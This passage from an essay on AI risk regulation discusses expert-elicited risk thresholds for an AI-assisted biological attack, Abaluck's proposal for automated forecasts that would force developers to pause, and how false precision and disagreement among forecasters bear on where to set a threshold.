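Subtracting medians is only a rough guide, but the table shows how much meeting a threshold in elicited risk depends on who is asked. The three sets of estimates concern the same attack and the same AI abilities, but only Righetti's reaches $100 billion. The dollar figures also depend on the value placed on a life. Righetti's abstract on GovAI's website gives about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, or roughly $12 million a death. At that value, the reviewers' figure would be $72 billion.

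Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, goes further and proposes letting forecasts trigger regulation automatically. He argues that rules tied to demonstrated abilities may come into force too late. An outside agency would run forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of specific disasters one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Above a set probability, the developer would have to pause until the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. He would first require the models to perform well against human forecasters.

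The condition in this scheme is a company's action, not a test result. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, and the outcome is an AI-assisted incident that kills at least a million people within the following year. Such a forecast can mislead in a way that the panels' forecasts don't, because if a company releases only models it has found to be safe, the risk given release may look low even though a forced release would be dangerous. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what each policy would cause are more relevant to decisions, but he thinks they would depend too much on the policy's details.

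He also leaves the trigger level open, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. Under that rule, four unrelated risks of 0.9% each would not reach a 1% trigger, although together they come to about 3.6%. The waiting period before a restart makes sense, because the weekly model forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2050 fell from 6% to below 5% in thirteen days. A 5% trigger without a waiting period would have stopped a company and let it restart within two weeks.

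### False precision and visible disagreement

Critics of such thresholds can object that 0.6% looks like a measurement but is a summary of guesses, and the reviewers' own ranges support this objection. Righetti found that a typical reviewer's 90% range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make a virus, two for the risk of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. The median range for deaths after the AI advance was 550 to 250,000 a year. At $8.75 million a life, that is about $5 billion to $2.2 trillion. A $100 billion threshold lies well inside that range, so these answers give no basis for treating $99 billion and $101 billion differently.

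The usual reply is that disagreement becomes visible only once people state numbers. In the cyber pilot, both groups could have agreed that a model able to solve the hardest task would help criminals, and only their numbers revealed that they meant very different things by this. A verbal consensus would probably also have hidden the two clusters in Righetti's survey.

There is a good case for having numbers rather than none, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold. A regulator that wants to use an elicited threshold can at least fix the panel, the wording of the questions and the rule for combining answers before the test, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to get the desired result. It could also ask what share of the panel puts the risk above the level that justifies a safeguard's cost. If nine in ten do, the exact median hardly matters, but if the panel splits evenly, the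 regulator should give more weight to the safeguard's cost and the harm from a wrong decision in either direction than to a small movement in the median.
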